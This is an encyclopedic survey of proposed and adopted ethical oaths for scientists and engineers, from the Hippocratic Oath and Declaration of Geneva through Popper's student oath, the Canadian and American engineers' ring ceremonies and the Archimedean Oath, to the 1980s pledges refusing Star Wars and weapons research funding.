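# Hippocratic-style oaths for scientists, engineers and academics: the main proposals and how they were received

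## What an oath is, and what the medical oath has that science lacks

A Hippocratic oath for scientists is a promise of ethical conduct, modelled on the one people associate with doctors, for researchers, engineers or programmers to make when they enter their field. Philosophers, physicists, engineers, students and programmers have drafted such oaths since the 1960s, and a few writers raised the idea earlier. Nuclear weapons prompted most of the early drafts. Later drafts responded to concerns such as research fraud, the 2008 financial crisis or the harm that software can do. Some were published in a journal but never adopted. Some universities offer an oath at graduation, and French law now requires new PhDs to take one.

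An oath is a solemn promise that someone makes aloud or in writing before witnesses, usually on entering a profession or receiving a degree. Garcés Giraldo (2016), in *Juramentos y promesas de profesionales de las áreas que trabajan con animales*, stresses that professionals who take an oath commit themselves publicly to principles for practising ethically. A pledge is a signed or spoken promise with less ceremony, though several drafters use "oath" and "pledge" interchangeably. A code of conduct is a written set of rules or principles that applies to a group's members whether or not they have sworn to it. Kathinka Evers (2000), in *Formulating International Ethical Guidelines for Science*, reported a worry that oaths make ethics look optional, since an oath concerns only the people who swear it. Evers, who ran the ethics committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU),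 regarded oaths as secondary to codes.

The claim that scientists have "adopted" an oath can mean that it is endorsed, used or required. People or organisations *endorse* an oath by putting their names to it, which is voluntary and creates no formal commitment, as Uppsala University's *Appeals and codes* points out about ethical appeals in general. An institution *uses* an oath when it offers the text at a ceremony, and *requires* it when a rule obliges candidates to take it, as a Colombian law of 1981 does for doctors. Even a required oath may lack enforcement, meaning a procedure for judging and penalising someone who breaks the oath, for instance by taking away a licence.

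### The ancient oath, part by part

The Hippocratic Oath survives in a collection of Greek medical texts written around 400 BC by followers of the physician Hippocrates. Nobody knows who wrote the oath, and most modern scholars doubt that Hippocrates did.

The new physician begins by calling on Apollo, the healing gods Asclepius, Hygieia and Panacea, and all the other gods and goddesses as witnesses. In W. H. S. Jones's English translation, he swears to carry out "this oath and this indenture". An indenture is a contract of apprenticeship, and the next part reads like one. He promises to hold his teacher equal to his own parents, share money with him when he is in need, and teach the teacher's family for free if they want to learn. He will pass the art on only to his own sons, his teacher's sons, and pupils who have signed the indenture and sworn the oath. *The Hippocratic Oath and Principles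 of Medical Ethics*, a commentary in *Pulmonary Chronicles*, interprets this as the language of a guild, whose members accept duties to the public in exchange for their privileges.

The physician then promises to use diet to benefit the sick and to do them no harm or injustice, though the phrase "first, do no harm" does not occur in the text. He will not give anyone a deadly drug, even on request, or suggest one, and he will not give a woman a pessary to cause an abortion. He leaves surgery, including the removal of stones, to people who specialise in it. In the houses he visits, he will not abuse the bodies of men or women, free or enslaved. Most of these promises concern particular acts, so an onlooker could often tell whether a physician had kept them, but would find it much harder to tell whether someone had kept a promise to serve humanity.

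The physician next swears to keep to himself anything he sees or hears, in his practice or outside it, that should not be repeated. The historian Ludwig Edelstein used this clause to attribute the oath to the Pythagorean school, whose members had a moral duty of secrecy. But the same rule appears in other Hippocratic writings and other ancient documents, as *Confidencialidad y juramentos medicos* notes, so it is weak evidence that the oath came from any one school.

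The oath ends with the physician asking for a lasting reputation for his life and art if he keeps his word, and for the opposite if he breaks it. It provides for no judge or hearing and leaves punishment to the gods and public opinion, which seems to have been too little in antiquity. The earliest surviving discussion of the oath is by Scribonius Largus, a Roman physician of the first century AD, and even then physicians were not living by it. Soranus of Ephesus, writing a little later, described some practitioners who followed the oath in rejecting all drugs for abortion, and others, himself included, who would prescribe them for the sake of the mother's health.

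### Doctors have not always sworn

Doctors have sworn this oath only intermittently since then, and its wording has changed, according to *Is the Writing on the Wall for Current Medical Oaths?* (Gamble, Holler and colleagues, 2019). By the tenth century translators had replaced the Greek gods with a single God, and a Latin version invoked the Trinity so that Christians could swear it. The earliest record of a medical school requiring an oath dates from the Renaissance, and the practice remained sporadic for several centuries afterwards. Students at Edinburgh recited a paraphrase in the 1700s, and those at Montpellier swore a modified version in the early 1800s. In America the oath was briefly popular in the mid-eighteenth century, but physicians who thought of their medicine as enlightened later came to see it as a burden.

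Eben Carey made the first survey of oaths at North American medical schools in 1928. He wrote to 79 schools, and 74 replied. Fourteen of those administered an oath, and 13 required students to take it. From the texts Carey collected, Gamble and colleagues could identify only two schools that used the Hippocratic Oath itself.

The revival owes much to the Second World War. In August 1947 a court at Nuremberg finished trying Nazi doctors, some of them for experiments on prisoners. The newly founded World Medical Association (WMA) was alarmed at the state of medical ethics, and it observed that the custom of swearing in new doctors had fallen into disuse or become a formality. A committee studied the oaths of the member associations for two years and drafted a replacement, which the WMA adopted in 1948 as the Declaration of Geneva. The declaration omits the gods and the curse of the Hippocratic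 oath. The doctor promises "solemnly, freely and upon my honour" to consecrate his or her life to the service of humanity, to put the patient's health first, to keep confidences, and to let no difference of religion, nationality, race or politics come between duty and patient. The clause most relevant to the Nazi crimes is a promise not to use medical knowledge against the laws of humanity, even under threat. The WMA, which calls the text a pledge, has amended it several times. In 2017 it added respect for the patient's autonomy and a duty on doctors to look after their own health, and it addressed the declaration to all practising physicians instead of only new ones.

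Later surveys show oath-taking becoming nearly universal in the United States and Canada:

| Year of the data | Schools in the survey | Schools with an oath | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 74 | 14 | 19% |
| 1958 | 96 | 69 | 72% |
| 1976–77 | 128 | 115 | 90% |
| 1993 | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| 2014–15 | 150 | 149 | 99% |

The surveyors used different methods, and many of the schools in the later rows did not exist in 1928, so the table shows the direction of change more reliably than its exact pace. The content of the oaths also changed. In 1993, 74 schools said they used the Hippocratic Oath, but only one used the original text. Robert Orr, who led that survey, told American Medical News (2006) that the profession was "sort of at cross-purposes", with oath-taking more common but the oaths less substantial.

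The 2014–15 survey supports his view, at least for anyone who thinks an oath should forbid particular acts. According to BioEdge's *Promises to keep*, 2% of schools kept the ban on intentional killing, 1.3% kept the ban on abortion, and 2% kept the ancient physician's explicit promise to abstain from sexual misconduct with patients and their families. Students swore by a deity in 7.7% of the oaths and to themselves in more than 40%. At about a quarter of schools, students promised to subordinate their conscience to the rules of governments and institutions or to the patient's preferences. At slightly more than a quarter, they promised always to obey their conscience. In a separate American survey, *The Use and Relevance of the Hippocratic Oath in 2015*, Dossabhoy, Feng and Desai found that 30 of the 67 schools that answered used more than one oath.

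So the tradition that scientists wanted to borrow was itself largely a twentieth-century revival, and its wording was still moving while they borrowed it.

### What stands behind the promise

A doctor's promise is supported by several things that its words do not mention. The doctor makes it to treat patients, particular people whom the doctor has met, who are better or worse off for the treatment, and who can complain or sue. The doctor also needs a licence, without which practising medicine is a crime. A body such as the General Medical Council in Britain or a state medical board in the United States can hear complaints and withdraw that licence.

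Enforcement in medicine does not depend on the oath. Disciplinary panels apply rules from statutes and from long codes of conduct, which descend from the code of medical ethics Thomas Percival published at Manchester in 1803. A doctor who injures a patient through carelessness may face a malpractice suit or lose the right to practise, but there is no separate penalty for breaking the Hippocratic Oath. American states were already licensing doctors in 1928, when four out of five medical schools in Carey's survey had no oath. Another field that copies the oath therefore copies only the ceremony and needs a separate means of enforcement.

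A physicist usually has no patient. A result in nuclear physics may hurt or help people whom the physicist will never meet, decades later, after many other people have made their own decisions. Evers thought it clear that no individual scientist can answer for every application of their work, and that the duties of the individual have to be balanced against those of the community. She added that one scientist may act as researcher, author, adviser and advocate, with duties that sometimes conflict. Physicists also need no licence to practise. An employer or a university can dismiss a physicist for inventing data, which is a breach of research integrity, meaning honesty and rigour in doing and reporting research. It has no comparable procedure for breaches of social responsibility, the duty to consider and answer for the effects of the work on other people and on nature, which was the subject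 of most of the early oaths for scientists.

A programmer is in some ways closer to the doctor, since software has users, some of whom can be named. But in most places anyone may write programs for a living, so a programmer expelled from a professional society for violating its code of conduct can keep working. Engineers are an exception among the technical professions because many countries license at least some of them. Canadian engineers have also had their own ritual since the 1920s.

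Many drafters have proposed an oath at graduation because the new PhD already has a ceremony and an institution that confers something of value. A university can also revoke a doctorate for fraud. But the existing ritual does not address conduct. A research scientist writing for PBS had sat through dozens of thesis defences and had never heard a professor mention the role of scientists in society or the standards a new one should live by. Supporters usually argue that an oath could fill that gap even without enforcement, if hearing the words makes people more aware of the principles. Others, including the French office for research integrity, have found the medical analogy more misleading than helpful.

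### Precedents before 1960

Fictional scientists swore oaths long before anyone asked real scientists to. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a utopian tale published after his death in 1626, the members of a research institute called Salomon's House decide together which discoveries to publish, and all swear to keep the rest secret. They reveal some of these secrets to the state but not others. Their oath includes no promise to do good, but Bacon saw that releasing knowledge could be dangerous, and he left the decision to the people who had discovered it. Three centuries later, according to Smith's *Hippocratic oath for scientists?* (2007), the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Ernest Rutherford on radioactivity, publicly called for scientists to take a Hippocratic oath. Irving Lerch, writing for the American Physical Society, also counts Albert Einstein among the idea's supporters.

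The best-known early expression of the idea of an oath for scientists is in Bertolt Brecht's play *Life of Galileo*. Smith reports that Brecht had the idea before the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but added it to the play only after the hydrogen bomb, in the 1955 version. In the penultimate scene, Galileo blames himself for recanting before the Inquisition. Had he held out, he says, scientists might have developed something like the doctors' oath and vowed to use their knowledge only for the good of humanity. The journal *Science* had already published a plea for a formal code of professional ethics for scientists on 16 June 1950. *Hippocratic Oath for the Sciences?* (1950) reported the plea to readers of Physics Today that August, with the proposed code described as an oath in the headline.

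### Sixteen oaths or ninety

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) identified sixteen such oaths for scientists or engineers proposed during the twentieth century, most of them after 1970. In a 2010 work that Garcés Giraldo cites, the Argentine physicist Guillermo Lemarchand put the number of initiatives worldwide at around ninety.

A few years of new proposals might explain some of the gap, but the larger reason is probably that the two counts used different criteria. Lemarchand's figure covers "oaths or ethical commitments", a looser category. Of the ten examples that Garcés Giraldo takes from him, three are medical (the ancient oath, the Prayer of Maimonides and the Declaration of Geneva) and two more are for statisticians and psychologists. The total grows again if codes are included. Farrar (2001), *Science body snubs 'impractical' ethics oath*, reported that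 Vivian Weil, who directed an ethics centre at the Illinois Institute of Technology, had collected 101 proposed or existing codes from scientists and engineers by early 2001. Some were titled oaths or pledges, and others manifestos, guidelines or declarations, according to Janet Raloff in *Science News*. Weil's centre had also put some 850 codes online, most of them from American institutions. The AAAS figure is a closer count of oaths written specifically for scientists and engineers, but it stops at the end of the twentieth century and so excludes the oaths for financial modellers and data scientists.

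## Popper's student oath and the oaths of engineers

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science best known for holding that scientific theories must be open to refutation, proposed an oath for science students at the International Congress of Philosophy in Vienna in 1968. The magazine *Encounter* printed his talk in March 1969, which is probably why Smith dates the proposal to that year. The congress proceedings included the talk as *The moral responsibility of the scientist* (1971).

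Popper argued that a pure scientist or scholar used to have only one duty beyond those that everybody has, which was to search for the truth, but that "this happy situation belongs to the past." He was thinking above all of the atomic bomb. Physicists had studied the nucleus out of curiosity, and less than seven years after the discovery of fission the United States dropped two bombs that depended on it. Popper's argument may not apply to every field, since a specialist in fossil snails seems to be in a different position from a nuclear physicist, although the nuclear physicists of the early 1930s did not know whether their own research would lead to weapons.

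Popper then went back to the Hippocratic Oath and found three parts in it: the apprentice's obligation to the teacher, the obligation to keep up the standards of the art and pass them on, and the obligation to help the suffering and keep their confidences. He noted that it was an oath for apprentices and not for graduates, which fits its clauses about the teacher. His own version is for students too, and it has three promises in a new order:

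1. The student's professional responsibility is to further the growth of knowledge.
2. The student owes respect to other people working in science, and loyalty to his or her teachers.
3. The student's overriding loyalty is to humanity as a whole.

The second promise leaves students free to disagree with their teachers. Ulrike Ackermann's *The cultural struggle for interpretive sovereignty* (2024) quotes Popper on the need to keep "critically re-examining" a discipline's inherited principles.

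The first and third promises can conflict. Suppose a student finds a much cheaper way to enrich uranium. The first promise is a reason to develop and publish the method, and the third is a reason to keep it secret. The word "overriding" gives the third promise precedence, but the student still has to work out whether publication would harm humanity, and Popper stressed "the limits and fallibility of our knowledge". On a strict reading, students would have to stop whenever they could imagine a serious harm, which would end a good deal of research. On a looser reading, they must think about consequences but stop only when they can foresee harm. The looser reading suits Popper better, because he thought people could foresee so little, but it means the growth of knowledge would usually take priority. No university seems to have adopted his text, so nobody has had to choose between the two readings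 in practice.

### Calls for an engineers' oath

An engineer usually has a client, an employer and, in many countries, a licence. A bridge designer also knows roughly who would be on the bridge if it collapsed. Engineers had heard a call for an oath two years before Popper spoke at the Vienna congress, when Science News published *Hippocratic Oath for Engineers Urged* on 12 March 1966.

Meredith Thring, who headed the mechanical engineering department at Queen Mary College in London, also called for an oath. He chaired the working party behind the London oath of 1987. In *Machines on a moral spectrum*, an extract from a lecture, he argued that engineers should serve human happiness as doctors serve health, and should swear to "dedicate their work towards the increase of human happiness" as far as they are able.

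To make this less vague, Thring ranked machines by how far they help people to realise their potential. Machines for disabled people, medicine, education and the arts rank highest. Below them are machines that save people from labour or danger, then transport, communications and computers. Engines, power conversion and cosmetic machines are lower still, and at the bottom are polluting or noisy machines and machines for destroying or torturing people. Thring said engineers must swear always to try to work on machines higher up the list. A. Kennaway, a mechanical engineer who commented at the lecture, had in mind the German technical graduates who had designed "a murder factory for millions of human beings".

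Thring's scale works well at the extremes but is harder to use in the middle, because an engine, which Thring put below both ambulances and computers, may end up in an ambulance or a tank. The scale also covers only what engineers choose to build, not how well they build it, so a badly designed wheelchair would still be near the top.

### The Canadian ceremony

When the 1966 call appeared, Canadian engineers had been taking an oath about the quality of their work for more than forty years. On 29 August 1907 a bridge under construction at Quebec City collapsed into the St Lawrence and killed 76 people. Its engineers had underestimated its weight and made key members too weak. *A Brief History of the Calling of An Engineer*, the official account by the Corporation of the Seven Wardens, which runs the ceremony, presents the oath as a response to the disaster. But Herbert Haultain, the mining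 engineer who thought of the oath, proposed it in January 1922, nearly fifteen years later. In his speech that day he complained that engineers lacked a unifying spirit, so fellowship was probably at least as strong a motive as safety.

Seven past presidents of the Engineering Institute of Canada formed a committee, and in October 1923 Haultain asked Rudyard Kipling for help. Kipling supplied the oath, which he called an Obligation, along with the ceremony and the design of an iron ring for the little finger of the working hand. Six engineers took the Obligation in Montreal on 25 April 1925, and 107 Toronto graduates followed a week later.

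Woodcock's *Engineering, the obligation* gives Kipling's wording. The engineer swears on "Honour and Cold Iron" not to tolerate or pass bad workmanship or faulty material, or be privy to anyone passing it. The engineer also promises not to refuse time, thought or care towards the "honour, use, stability and perfection" of the works, to take fair wages openly, to guard his or her reputation without angling for favours, and to resist professional jealousy and the belittling of colleagues. Kipling assumed that engineers would sometimes fail. His engineer asks those present to pardon in advance "my assured failures and derelictions", whereas the ancient physician asked for disgrace if he broke his word. The engineer then prays that in moments of temptation or weariness the memory of the Obligation, and of the company who heard it, will "aid, comfort and restrain".

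In 2022 the corporation began a review after members of the profession asked for a more inclusive ceremony. The review found that the ritual was not serving its purpose for a significant proportion of participants. The Corporation of the Seven Wardens (2024) decided to put the best traditional elements into a modernised ceremony, rather than keep an interim version, refine it further or write a completely modern one. APEGA (2024), which regulates engineers in Alberta, announced that a poem by one of its employees would replace a Kipling poem in the ceremony. Engineers Canada (2025) noted that the new version was due to launch in Montreal on the hundredth anniversary of the first ceremony.

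*The Calling of an Engineer*, a briefing for students in Ottawa (Laughton, 2026), includes the new Obligation. It replaces "betters" and equals with mentors and peers. The engineer now answers to "my own conscience, before the world" instead of to a soul before its Maker, and the closing reference to God's help is gone. The one substantive change is that Kipling's engineer promised not to be *privy* to the passing of faulty material, whereas today's promises not to *participate* in it. An engineer who merely knows about another team's faulty work clearly breaks the old promise, but the case that they break the new one depends on the word "tolerate", which replaces Kipling's "suffer".

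Candidates still hold a chain of cold iron as they speak, and the ceremony includes an anvil and hammer. Laughton told the Ottawa students that attendance is voluntary, that the ring has no bearing on professional qualification and that, contrary to a common belief, the rings do not come from the fallen bridge. Registration cost 40 or 50 Canadian dollars plus tax. More than half a million people have taken the Obligation, and 28 local branches, called camps, now administer it.

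### The American ring

Ohio engineers wrote to the Canadian wardens in October 1953 about bringing the ceremony to the United States. Copyright and "other conflicting factors" prevented this, according to the 2011 ceremony manual of the Order of the Engineer, the body that grew out of the attempt. A group in Ohio began planning an American equivalent in 1966, and Cleveland State University held the first ceremony on 4 June 1970. The manual gives the number of participants as 170, while the Order's *The Celebration* gives 87. The larger figure is probably right, since Cleveland State University's *Hooding and Induction Ceremony* also gives nearly 170.

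Candidates begin by saying "I am an engineer" and declare deep pride in their profession. They pledge integrity, fair dealing, tolerance and respect, and devotion to the profession's standards and dignity. They acknowledge an obligation to serve humanity by "making the best use of the Earth's precious wealth". They promise to take part in "none but honest enterprises", to give their skill and knowledge without reservation for the public good when needed, and to do their utmost. Each candidate then puts a hand through a large ceremonial ring and receives a small stainless steel one.

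The Order describes the Obligation as a composite of several creeds. Two of its promises, to give one's utmost and to take part only in honest enterprise, closely match the Engineer's Creed, which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted in June 1954. The Creed also includes a promise to place "the public welfare above all other considerations", but the Obligation has no such ranking.

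The Order counts more than 300 local sections, called links, and over half a million inductees. Cleveland State's page gives the number of links as 189, which is probably out of date because the Order's 2018 manual already mentions a Link 232. American universities are still adopting the ceremony. In Kent State University's *Kent State Engineers Begin a Lasting Tradition*, the dean who introduced it there says she had never gone through it herself. But the Order's inductees make up a much smaller share of American engineers than their Canadian counterparts do of engineers in Canada, and Petroski (2011) observed that Americans had not taken to wearing the ring nearly as much as Canadians had.

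### The Archimedean Oath

Students at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) wrote the Archimedean Oath. It is named after Archimedes of Syracuse, whose life, according to the preamble, showed as early as antiquity that technology can be used for good or ill.

Sources disagree about the date of the Archimedean Oath. *Serment doctoral d'intégrité scientifique* (2022), a dossier on the French doctoral oath, gives 1993. But EPFL's *The Archimedean Oath highlighted at SEFI 2024 Conference* (2024) reports that four physics students drafted the first version in 1990, while Switzerland was debating nuclear energy after the Chernobyl disaster. EPFL's ethics charter (2019) states that students began proposing the oath to graduates in January 1990. Since the school's own documents agree, 1990 is the right date, and 1993 may belong to a later version.

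The wording has changed since. EPFL's *Serment d'Archimède* (2022), which chemistry graduates signed that October, commits them to practise for the good of people, with respect for human rights and the environment. They promise to take responsibility for their acts and never shift it onto others, to improve their professional skills, and to pay particular attention to projects that could have military purposes. They also promise to disclose important information if withholding it would endanger anyone, to see that the disclosure leads to concrete measures, and to try to get their firms to take the oath's concerns into account.

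The current *Archimedean Oath*, on the page of the student association AGEPoly, keeps most of the older version. It drops the promise to improve one's skills and softens the refusal to shift responsibility into accepting "fair responsibility" for one's projects. Graduates now promise always to put ethics and justice before their own interests or those of their profession, while the older version asked them only not to let such interests dominate them.

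Signing the oath was probably not required across EPFL, although AGEPoly writes that graduates historically signed it to receive their diplomas. The charter calls the oath "proposed", and Ingrid Le Duc, an EPFL educational adviser, said in 2024 that it was not well known and that departments used different versions in different ways. In 2025 the students reworked it with the administration, and graduates heard it at the main graduation ceremony on 4 October. It no longer needs a signature. Neither EPFL nor AGEPoly says how many people have taken it.

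### Public welfare, competence and loyalty

| Text | Public welfare | Competence and care | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | Overriding loyalty to humanity | Further the growth of knowledge | Respect for other scientists, loyalty to teachers |
| Thring | Work to increase human happiness | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Canadian Obligation | Nothing explicit | Pass no bad workmanship or faulty material; apply full care | Guard one's reputation; do not belittle colleagues |
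| American Obligation | Serve humanity; give skill for the public good when needed | Give one's utmost | Devotion to the profession's standards and dignity |
| Archimedean Oath (2025) | Work for the good of people, human rights and the environment | Pass on information rigorously and honestly | Put ethics and justice before the profession's interests |

The Canadian text is the most exact about workmanship but never mentions public safety. Thring's text and the Lausanne students' text mention public safety but are less exact about workmanship. None of the five promises loyalty to an employer. That duty appears in the NSPE's code of conduct, which requires engineers to act for each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees" and to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount".

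Suppose a manager tells an engineer to sign off the design of a footbridge. The design meets every legal requirement, but the engineer has calculated that a dense crowd could make the bridge collapse, a case the building rules do not cover.

Thring's scale is little help, because a footbridge is respectable transport, though his general promise to increase happiness counts against approving the design. The American Obligation is not much better, because the project is honest in that nobody is lying or stealing, and an engineer could sincerely believe that approving a lawful design upholds the standards of the profession. Its promise to serve humanity suggests the engineer should refuse, but it does not mention safety or name any act an engineer must refuse. The 1954 Creed would have been clearer, since it puts public welfare first.

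The Canadian Obligation directly covers *passing* the work. The engineer has promised full care for the stability of the works, and a bridge that its own designer expects to fail under a crowd is bad workmanship by any ordinary definition, even if the materials are sound and the drawings competent. The failure would also be much like the one at Quebec. The Obligation would be weaker if the danger came from the purpose of the design instead of a flaw in it, since an engineer could build an excellent missile without violating the Obligation.

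Refusing to sign may not be enough, because the manager can find someone else. The Archimedean Oath goes furthest on this point, requiring the engineer to pass on the information about the danger and make sure that somebody acts on it. Under the NSPE's code, the engineer should also refuse to sign, because the word "paramount" ranks the public above the employer. A code can have a disciplinary procedure behind it, which none of the oaths has.

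The oaths also do not protect the engineer's job. The Institute for Social Inventions, whose working party Thring chaired, thought the biggest obstacle to an oath's acceptance was probably what would happen to people who ended up out of work because they obeyed it. Robert Jungk and colleagues in Austria first considered an insurance scheme that would pay "conscience money" to scientists who resigned on ethical grounds, but it proved too expensive. They instead set up a fund to finance alternative research institutes where such people could work, and four or five of these were established on the continent. So few institutes could employ only a small number of people, and they might have little work for a bridge engineer.

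### Why the ceremonies lasted

The ceremonies in Canada and the United States have outlived nearly every other oath of this kind, probably more because of their organisation than their wording. Popper and Thring wrote promises and left others to find an occasion for them, whereas Haultain had a committee before he had a text. Today the Corporation of the Seven Wardens grants charters to camps near engineering schools, where volunteer engineers run a ceremony for each new class. The ceremony is independent of the universities, so it does not need a sympathetic dean. The corporation also controls the text and the ring through copyright and trademarks. The American Order is looser, but its manual requires certain parts of the ceremony, including the full Obligation.

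The Lausanne oath had committed authors and a more demanding text, but it depended on successive groups of students and on departments that each did things their own way. After more than thirty years, many people at the school did not know about it. Its supporters have since concentrated on getting it into the main graduation ceremony.

The engineers' ceremonies also require little of those who take part. The American Order charges 15 dollars for induction, according to the manual, and has no dues or meetings afterwards. Hardly any engineer favours faulty material, and neither Obligation requires graduates to give up a class of employer, as a refusal of military work would. Graduates receive a ring that other engineers recognise and a welcome from people already in the profession. The ceremonies are therefore easy to join, which is a reason not to treat the million rings as evidence that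 their wearers made a difficult commitment.

British engineers still had no equivalent oath when Professional Engineering published *‘Hippocratic Oath for engineers’ suggested in plan to strengthen profession’s ethics*. The plan recommended exploring whether to develop one.

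## Pledges to refuse weapons work in the 1980s

In the 1980s scientists began asking one another to refuse military work. None of the engineers' ceremonies required graduates to turn down a particular kind of work.

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to devise a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Science for the People's *Science and the Military* (1988), a special issue of a magazine with roots in scientists' opposition to the Vietnam War, puts SDI's budget at 980 million dollars in 1983 and a proposed 5.7 billion in 1988, more than NASA's research budget. In 1984 the programme opened an office to attract universities and small businesses. Universities received 24 million dollars from SDI in 1985 and 133 million in 1986, in constant 1982 dollars.

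In 1988 Guillermo Lemarchand estimated that 30% of the world's scientists, engineers and technicians were working on military research and development, according to Science for Peace's *An Oath for Scientists?*. He estimated that they spent 1.7 billion hours a year on "the planet's destruction", equivalent to about 850,000 people working full time. Lemarchand was campaigning for an oath, and his figures are rough. But military money clearly dominated American public research. Robert Park of the American Physical Society said in 1986 that the Pentagon controlled 73% of federal research and development, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*.

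Scientists who objected to weapons work could promise to refuse a specific kind, such as research funded by the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or promise more generally to put humanity first, which left each signer to decide what work to refuse.

### The Uppsala Code

Between 1981 and 1984, a few researchers from fields including theology, law and the natural sciences met at Uppsala University in Sweden, where they worked, to discuss the ethics of research. Their discussions led to *The Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists* (Gustafsson, Rydén and colleagues, 1984), published in the Journal of Peace Research.

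The preamble to the Uppsala Code is reprinted in Fawcett's *The ethics of science and scholarship* (1994). Its drafters thought modern warfare so dangerous that they doubted whether scientists could justify helping to develop weapons. *The Uppsala Code and AI Ethics*, by limmen, summarises the firmer points that follow, which oppose research that leads to weapons or significant ecological damage and forbid directing research so that its consequences conflict with basic human rights.

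But the code leaves scientists to judge their own projects. They must sincerely try to assess the consequences, make their judgement known, and refrain from research they consider unethical. The drafters admitted that this assessment is "always difficult and sometimes impossible", since scientists seldom control how others apply their results. A radar specialist could honestly follow all these steps and keep working for the air force. The duty to make the judgement known is probably the most useful part, because it lets colleagues argue with that judgement. The drafters also wanted the scientific community to support people who stop their research on these grounds, but they named no fund or procedure for this.

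### The boycott of missile-defence money

The largest refusal of the decade began in May 1985 at Cornell University, where Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, and David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, campaigned against accepting grants from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started a similar campaign. The SDI office had been boasting that the academic response to its funding was "immediate and overwhelming".

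The signers of the joint pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that participants would lend their institution's name to a programme of dubious scientific validity, whose managers wanted prestigious names to help win votes in Congress. They therefore promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and encouraged others to join them. The promise covered only SDI funding, so a physicist who signed could still study lasers with a grant from elsewhere.

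By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today. In October, *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that 42 of 56 physicists and 25 of 42 mathematicians at Princeton had signed. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) put the number of campuses involved at more than 40. By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. By the start of 1988 the pledge had more than 7,000 American signers and 12,000 worldwide, over 3,000 of them in Japan. The American signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's twenty top-rated physics departments.

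Many of these people signed because they thought the shield would not work. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, called the scheme "hare-brained nonsense". Another laureate, Sheldon Glashow of Harvard, thought physicists took the idea of a foolproof defence as an insult to their scientific judgement more than to their morals. This helps to explain why the boycott grew so quickly, since people who were willing to design weapons they thought would work could sign it as well as pacifists.

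Staff at government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, and for some of them a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories and others instead wrote a letter to Congress for them to sign. It asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research and did not commit signers to refusing any work. More than 2,100 people from over 130 laboratories signed it.

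### Objections to the boycott

In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about the goals of SDI but objected to colleagues pressing one another over whose money to take. He argued that academics rightly judge each other's work on its merits, but damage the university when they also judge which causes are just. At Cornell, some opponents originally wanted to ban SDI research from the campus. The university's vice-president for research thought they backed off because a ban would have been an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. A voluntary pledge avoids most of that problem, but it can still create the pressure Ruina objected to, since a young physicist may not feel free to decline when three quarters of the department's faculty have signed.

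Scientists also faced pressure not to speak out, from people who controlled funding. In 1985 the director of an Army engineering laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to stop collaborating with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI, though he withdrew the order after criticism. In 1986 Donald Hicks, in charge of the Pentagon's research contracts, said that critics were "free to keep their mouths shut" and that he was free not to fund them. The Pentagon said he had been speaking hypothetically.

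In *A Disquieting Refusal*, a dissent in the Harvard student newspaper, Nolan (1985) found it ironic that physicists declared the project technically unfeasible, since research was one way to find out whether a defence could work. Most physicists seem to have partly agreed. A polling firm hired by the Union of Concerned Scientists interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, and 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction, against 29% who did not. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. The pledge, which refused SDI money for research of any kind, was stricter than the profession's average opinion.

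It also covered work that had no obvious connection to missiles. Charles, in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, described J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell who used SDI money to fund research on growing semiconductor crystals. Chris Moore, who helped found a student group at Cornell to examine research funding, argued that even scientists whose research is harmless endorse Star Wars by taking its money. This argument is reasonable for SDI in 1985, when its officials were citing universities' interest as a sign of support. Moore also wanted to apply it to military money in general, where it is weaker because people don't normally see accepting a Navy grant for oceanography as endorsing a particular weapon.

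### What the boycott achieved

In October 1987 a spokesman for the SDI office told Science for the People that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". If the aim was to deprive the programme of researchers, he was largely right. Its funding for universities rose more than fivefold in the year after the boycott began. It fell to 101 million dollars in 1987, still four times the 1985 figure. James Ionson, who ran the office that dealt with universities, had set out to recruit the most brilliant minds in the country. When many of them declined, he said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. Another official pointed out that very little SDI research was basic research, so the programme could do without most physics departments.

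The organisers had also hoped to persuade Congress and the public, and they probably had more success there. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, admitted in 1986 that "we're losing a little bit" and said the signatures were having a lot of impact. Congress tried to cut 2 billion dollars from Reagan's request for 1988. A congressional aide who worked on the issue could not tell how much of the change was due to the boycott, because so many other groups of scientists had been raising doubts. Examples included the laboratory letter and an American Physical Society study of April 1987, which concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research to find out whether weapons such as lasers could provide an effective defence. Neither the letter nor the study involved a promise, so it is hard to say what the promise added beyond the publicity of famous people turning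 down money.

Learned societies could take a position without binding their members. About 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on a set of resolutions, nearly twice the usual turnout for its elections, and 57% backed one withholding the society's support from SDI. Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that the resolution barred people representing the society from seeking SDI money. Individual mathematicians remained free to apply.

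### Germ weapons, and then all weapons

Biologists copied the boycott in autumn 1987, when the Committee for Responsible Genetics, a Boston group, and a coalition concerned with universities began circulating a pledge "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching that will further" chemical and biological warfare agents. Garcés Giraldo lists it as the oath of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) biologists. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist there, helped start it, but any biologist or chemist could sign.

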